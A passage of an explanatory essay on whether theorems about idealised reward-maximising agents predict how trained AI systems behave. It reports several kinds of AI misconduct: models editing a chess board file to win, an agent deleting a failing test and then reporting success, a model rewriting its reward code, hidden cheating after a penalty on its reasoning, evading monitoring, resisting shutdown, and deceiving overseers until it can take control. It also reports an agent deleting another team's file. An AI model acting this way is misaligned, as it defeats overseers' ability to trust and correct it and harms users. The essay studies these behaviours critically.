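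Two papers give formal proofs that reward-maximisers will tamper with their reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) assumes that the agent can take control of its reward channel in any state, that doing so always yields the maximum reward of 1, and that the task always yields less. Tampering then gives a higher total reward than any amount of honest work. For example, if the agent discounts each future step by a tenth and the task yields 0.6 per step, tampering from the start gives a total of 10, while doing one honest step first gives 9.6. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that act optimally on their beliefs, and adds that they will resist shutdown because an agent that is off receives no reward.

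Unlike Ring and Orseau's arguments, these are proofs, but they are short because their assumptions contain most of the conclusion. If an action carries no penalty and yields more reward than anything else can, the best policy is obviously to take it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* notes that in most work on wireheading, exploiting the reward channel is the optimal policy, and the open question is whether agents find it. Ring and Orseau had set that question aside with their assumption about exploration.

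*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which surveys the same reasoning informally, goes further than the theorems. It argues that the mere possibility of future tampering would give an agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now. An agent that expected humans to shut it down if they caught it would behave well until it had a workable plan to take control. The worked case supports part of this argument, since an agent with less than a 60% chance of success does better to keep working. The rest depends on how far ahead the agent plans and whether it expects its chances to improve.

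Exploration can itself be dangerous. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* points out that an agent certain to learn the best policy in a general environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that do irreversible damage. The paper describes a deliberately pessimistic agent that, once used to high rewards, avoids unfamiliar situations in which it cannot rule out low ones. It proves that this agent learns to do at least as well as its best mentor, and that it never takes a simple unsafe action that the mentors would never take. The agent's total shortfall over *T* steps grows roughly as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, so its average shortfall per step falls to about a tenth when it runs a thousand times as long.

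Hibbard's approach has also gained firmer foundations, but it still lacks a general proof. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter showed how to give AIXI a wide range of utility functions in place of reward, including several that earlier researchers had proposed. They proved that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make very little difference. Without that condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* scores 1 − 1/*t*. The agent should press the button eventually, but it would always score higher by waiting one more step.

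Hibbard's remedy defines utility over the agent's model of its environment, so it does not carry over to an agent that has no such model. Kim and Lee (2026) described one in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Their agent predicts the total reward from each action directly, and they proved that it eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour. All the universal agents previously proved optimal had used explicit models of their environment. The argument about controlling the source of reward still applies to the model-free agent.

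### Agents inside their world

AIXI resembles a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but is not in the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls an agent of this kind Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to understand. Emmy is made of the same material as everything around her, so she has to reason about herself as well. A part of her own reasoning might also threaten her by becoming powerful enough to pursue a different goal.

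Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already taken this idea to its limit with a model in which the environment performs all of the agent's computation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, thought this model seemed to capture all the problems of embedded agents. But in its most extreme form the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory, and they doubted that one could learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. Dewey had found the same difficulty with utility-maximisers in general.

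Wyeth and Hutter studied a more modest change, called joint AIXI, in which the agent predicts its own actions under the same rules as its observations. Other researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter analyzed a very simple environment, where each observation repeats the action before it, and proved that for some sequences of actions the agent's predictions never settle on this rule. They proved this only for actions selected by an adversary, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. They also proved that rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

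Wyeth and Hutter preferred an approach from researchers at MIRI, who gave AIXI a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Such an agent can reason consistently about a world that contains other agents like itself. It is also easier to approximate than the original AIXI, because there is a limit-computable version of the oracle. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter called a serious limitation.

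*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a similar device for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Standard game theory prescribes betrayal even against an exact copy of oneself. The embedded agent cooperates with its copy because it expects the copy to make the same choice. An agent modeled as separate from its world has no reason to make that inference, so some conclusions drawn from AIXI-like agents may not hold for embedded ones.

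*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also corrects a conjecture about Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues described in 2023. Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own later behaviour. Catt and colleagues expected it to learn to act optimally, except perhaps with some exotic sets of hypotheses. The paper constructs a counterexample with the standard set of hypotheses, which consists of all computable environments, and shows that planning any fixed number of steps ahead does not fix the problem. Agents that plan further and further ahead as they gain experience do converge, but only to behaviour that is best according to their own beliefs.

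## Whether results about hypothetical agents apply to systems that get built

Muehlhauser and Hibbard hoped to learn how future AI systems would behave from arguments about agents like AIXI. They did not write the inference out in full, but it needs something like these steps:

1. Every agent in a certain formal class behaves in a certain way. For example, a well-informed agent that maximises reward takes control of its reward signal if it can.
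2. Some real system belongs to that class or comes close to it.
3. The conclusion still holds for systems that only come close.
4. Therefore the real system will tend to behave that way.

The premise that a trained AI system is close to a reward-maximiser takes the place of Drexler's margin of safety, but researchers have no agreed way to measure how close it is.

### Proofs about machines that nobody could run

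Few people dispute the theorems, but some doubt that a theorem about an impossible machine is about AI. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, argues in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, published on Meaningness, that AI concerns machines people could build at least in principle. Mathematicians often prove that an algorithm gets the right answer "in the limit". If quick arithmetic shows that it would still be far from the answer after a trillion years on 10<sup>100</sup> processors, Chapman counts the proof as mathematics, not AI. AIXI*tl* is far too slow to pass this test.

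He criticises proofs that an algorithm eventually succeeds. Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box is different, because the plan that earns more reward is the same however an agent finds it. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* (2020), which presents an AIXI-like agent designed not to seek power outside its task, also defends the study of hypothetical agents, on the grounds that researchers have to replace the informal idea of "future AI" with a definite algorithm before they can prove anything about it. The paper expresses the hope that designers can later carry the agent's safe features over to practical systems, with proper analysis.

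That is a fair reason to study such agents. It leaves all the difficulty in the later steps.

### Does a trained system maximise reward?

Muehlhauser and Hibbard thought AIXI-like agents resembled future systems in one critical respect, that both have to explore and learn models of the world. But an agent can learn an excellent model without choosing its actions to get reward, and the results about tampering require an agent that does both.

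The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is usually not what a trained system pursues. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, a common family of training procedures. The system acts, the trainers' software computes a reward, and the software then adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The simplest version of the adjustment is

change in *θ* = *α* × *R* × ∇ log *π*(*a*)

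where *θ* stands for the parameters, *α* is a small step size, *R* is the reward, and ∇ log *π*(*a*) is the direction of change that makes the action *a* more likely. The formula contains only the action that the system took. AIXI can work out that an action it has never tried would pay well, but this procedure can't reinforce an action until the system happens to take it.

If a system would tamper with its reward once in a million attempts, and its trainers run 10,000 attempts, the chance that it tampers at all is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, training never reinforces tampering, however large the reward would have been.

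Turner's example is a robot that gets a reward when it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever was happening inside the robot when it succeeded, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward and still have no reason to press it. Turner also compares training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who care about other things too. Selecting systems for high reward also selects for everything that accompanied reward in training.

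This is the strongest objection to the argument, but it applies to fewer systems than it first seems to. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that many other learning algorithms do treat reward as a target. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to LessWrong, asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones do. A game-playing program that searches ahead for the move with the best predicted result is much closer to AIXI than Turner's robot is.

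Language models also differ in that, before receiving any reward, they learn to predict enormous amounts of text, some of it about cheating, grading and reward. If that raises the chance of tampering from one in a million to one in a hundred, the system will tamper about 100 times in 10,000 attempts and training will reinforce it. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had not appreciated this in 2022.

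Similar doubts apply to theorems on whether AI agents will seek power, which the philosopher David Thorstad criticises in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The best-known of these theorems, which Turner and colleagues published in 2021, shows roughly that for most reward functions the best policy keeps the agent's options open. However, "most" refers to a mathematical collection of possible reward functions, and training does not pick a system's aims at random from that collection.

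### How much error the conclusion can absorb

Even if a system does pursue reward, it will not do so perfectly. Whether that matters depends on how much honest work pays. Suppose tampering earns 1 a step, honest work earns *h*, and the system tampers on a fraction *f* of its steps. Its average reward is then

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

so a system that averages 0.9 must have tampered on at least this share of its steps:

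| Reward from honest work | Least tampering needed to average 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.5% |
| 0.6 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | none |

The conclusion therefore has a wide margin for error when honest work brings little reward, but the margin shrinks to nothing as that reward approaches the reward for tampering. This is about as close as the extended sense of exploratory engineering comes to Drexler's way of handling error. The conclusion also assumes that the system gets near the highest available reward, and a system that never discovers how to tamper may keep receiving a reward of 0.6 indefinitely.

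### The case for ideal agents first

Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, defended the institute's methods in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). MIRI looked for problems that researchers could not solve even if the challenge were much simpler, for instance with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal.

His precedent was chess, which Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last and chess moves don't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by working through every possible continuation. No computer could finish the search, but programmers now had the idea of a tree of moves and could look for ways to search only part of it. *Unbounded analysis*, an explanation of the method on the AI Alignment Forum, draws the general lesson that anyone who can't solve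 a problem with infinite computing power certainly can't solve it with less.

As a test problem, Soares asked how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with diamond. Nobody knew how, though people did know, in principle, how to program it to get high scores from a box that asks questions and marks the answers. The program would consider every possible explanation of the box's behaviour, as AIXI does, and choose the answers it expected to score highest. But it would not examine the contents of those explanations, so it could not identify and count the carbon atoms in a predicted future.

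The box also had to be indestructible. Otherwise, Soares wrote, the highest-scoring plan would very likely be to break the box open and alter it to always give top marks. This restates the delusion-box result in plain language and shows that the prediction was about an exhaustive search.

Soares's readers on LessWrong were divided over whether it helps to assume unlimited computing power. Jacob Cannell, who favoured neural networks, thought the assumption might make the right method harder to find. He gave the example of simulating an infinite universe, where the practical solution is to compute only the parts that somebody will look at, as video games do. Someone who begins with unlimited power may never think of that solution. Soares replied that researchers could always leave the extra power unused. Another reader answered that the assumption could still direct their attention to the wrong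 problems.

Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI system builds a picture of the world at many levels of detail. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected the programmer not to know, because the system was "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". In 2026, the second answer is much closer to the truth.

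Building capable systems turned out not to require a detailed theory. But Soares's main concern was safety, and there his argument has held up better. He cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillation. One of the resulting circuits contained no oscillator and instead worked as a radio, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. Testing the design in a simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed the problem. Soares concluded that developers of very capable systems would need to understand the search as well as test its results.

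### How far the rocket analogy goes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the same case in a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), set in a world that has aeroplanes but no theory of how planets move. Beth works at the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", where she studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an airless, perfectly round Earth for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that people who knew how to reach the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she finds it alarming that nobody can solve it.

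She also values precision because it lets colleagues prove each other wrong. An inventor with a vague design can answer any objection by saying that the rocket won't do that.

The cannonball problem has a short answer. To stay in orbit at ground level, the ball needs a speed of

√(*gR*) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *R* is the Earth's radius in metres. A real rocket needs about 9.4 km/s to reach a low orbit, so the ideal figure is about 16% too low. Engineers can explain the difference almost entirely, because the laws that govern the cannonball also govern the rocket's losses to gravity and air resistance.

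Nobody can calculate a similar correction for the step from AIXI to a trained language model, because no accepted theory predicts which features of the ideal agent the model will share or how large the differences will be.

Yudkowsky could accept this, since Beth's world has no theory of orbits either. She is in the same position as Newton before he found his laws. The grant proposal in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 grant program* instead compared the search for formal foundations of AI with Tsiolkovsky's derivation of the rocket equation in 1903. But Tsiolkovsky could be confident about rockets because he started from laws of motion that physicists had tested for two centuries. The dialogue supports basic research in the hope of finding such laws, but it does not show that anyone should trust predictions from researchers' current models.

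The cannonball analogy is also persuasive partly because readers know how celestial mechanics developed, and so know that the cannonball is the right thing to study. Even in that case, according to *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, Newton's mechanics was useful for a flight to the Moon but far from sufficient, and many of the other problems were at least as hard.

Beth goes further and gives almost no chance of success to any plan that nobody can reason about rigorously. That is too strong as a general rule. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of their efficiency in 1824, and engine builders learned from boiler explosions. Yudkowsky's rule makes more sense if failures would do too much harm for people to learn by trial and error, as he believes of very advanced AI, but higher stakes would not make an idealised model more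 accurate.

### A sceptical review, and MIRI's later course

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research before deciding on a grant. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered particularly noteworthy, and four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews. Daniel Dewey, who had proposed value learners in 2011 and by then worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

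Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy described the five results as roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced all the leading systems, so that condition has largely been met. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. That may have been true, but Open Philanthropy had no good way to check.

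The review is less damaging to the transfer argument than to MIRI. Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. Four of the five results were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements too hard to check, and the other was about programs that reason about themselves. None dealt with agents that tamper with their reward. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with explaining early and in detail why it might be hard to give AI systems the right goals.

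MIRI had already started a second research programme in May 2016 to study how to make systems descended from existing machine learning safe. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* records a much larger grant a year later, of $3.75 million over three years. In January 2021, MIRI's home page still described its work as "foundational mathematical research", although the institute had just told supporters that its newer research had gone worse than it hoped. In January 2024, without disowning its earlier models, MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over technical research because it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the problem in time.

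### Three kinds of cheating

By then, experimenters could look for the predicted behaviour in trained systems. Researchers use "reward hacking" for almost any case in which an AI system gets a good score without doing what its designers wanted. The term covers three behaviours that the formal results treat differently:

| Behaviour | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed test | Passes the test without doing the task, and leaves the test as it was | A program stores the expected answers instead of calculating them |
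| Altering the test | Changes the test or the information that goes into it | An agent deletes a test that it fails |
| Seizing the reward signal | Sets its own reward, whatever the test would have shown | An agent rewrites the code that computes its reward |

Bird and Layzell's radio exploited a flawed test in 2002, so expecting other systems to do the same didn't require a theory of AIXI. Ring and Orseau, and Dewey, predicted that agents would alter the source of their rewards or the information they received from it, and these predictions cover the other two cases.

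*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts a clear case of AI systems altering a test. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 model hacked its environment in 88% of runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board position, and never won by ordinary play. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

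The experiment closely resembles the formal case in one way, because honest play earned nothing and any success had to come from cheating. It differs considerably in another, because the models had finished training and received no reward for winning, so they had no reward signal to seize. They may have been repeating habits from training or taking the instruction to win too literally.

Systems also alter tests in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format deleted a failing test, then reported the conversion as complete.

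There is much less evidence of systems taking control of their reward signal. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, first through flattery and eventually by altering checklists. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward, which it had never had in training. It rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. The result shows that a model rewarded for milder cheating can go on to the behaviour that Ring and Orseau described, though it rarely did.

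### Cheating during training

The formal results are about agents that receive rewards, so evidence from training is most directly relevant. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) reported for Google that its Argon model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage.

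Google also described a smaller training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during the run, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of how much it cheated, the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

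The penalty was part of the reward, and the model learned to satisfy it in the easiest way. A theorist of reward-maximisers would expect this, but Turner's account predicts it equally well, since training would discourage the words while still reinforcing the shortcuts.

The two accounts make different predictions when a system has to choose between reward and the task. Turner called an agent a "reward optimiser" if it reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied something close to this in OpenAI models that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning but not yet safety training. According to *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* on LessWrong, the models became more likely to favour whatever they believed the grader would reward, even against the wishes of the user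 or developer.

This is the best evidence so far that training can move a real system towards the formally defined class of agents. It does not show that such a system would pursue reward by any available means, and the companies do not release models in that state.

### What experiments have changed

In 2014 almost no AI system was capable enough to tamper with its own tests, so an argument about ideal agents was one of the few ways to show that the problem might arise. Researchers can now show sceptics examples of systems that deleted a test or edited a chessboard. Experiments can also measure how often this happens, which the theorems did not do.

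Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, began publishing a comparison of leading models in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test for reward hacking uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures combine several behaviours. In one scenario, an agent told to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, which was reckless but had nothing to do with seizing a reward.

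An optimal reward-maximiser would always take a safe opportunity to tamper, so a tampering rate of 0.8% is hard to reconcile with the idea that every capable trained system is close to such an agent. One model cheated almost 80 times as often as another in the same scenarios, which supports Muehlhauser and Hibbard's complaint that testing applies only to particular existing systems. Experimental results, like results about hypothetical agents, may therefore transfer poorly to other systems.

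A low rate of cheating in tests can also mislead if the system recognises that it is being tested. A system that cheats only when it expects not to be caught could score as well as an honest one. OpenAI and Apollo Research use the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about graders and oversight outside the task.

The formal models can be tested because they predict what should change the rate of cheating. This answers the sceptics' fair objection that a theory is worthless if it counts both high and low rates in its favour. A reward-seeking system should cheat more when it is less likely to be caught, when it has longer to benefit, and when honest work earns less reward. A system with a fixed habit of cheating should respond much less to any of these changes. Experimenters could, for example, replace Stockfish with an opponent that the model beats half the time and see whether it still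 edits the board. If the rate barely changed, that would support Turner's account and suggest that the theorems are a poor guide to trained systems.

Nobody can run this test on systems that do not exist yet, which are the ones Muehlhauser and Hibbard cared about. Researchers can test whether cheating follows the predicted pattern in today's models, and whether the pattern strengthens or weakens as models become more capable. To draw conclusions about later systems, they have to extend that trend, and they still have no established law, like those Tsiolkovsky relied on, from which to work out how far it will hold.
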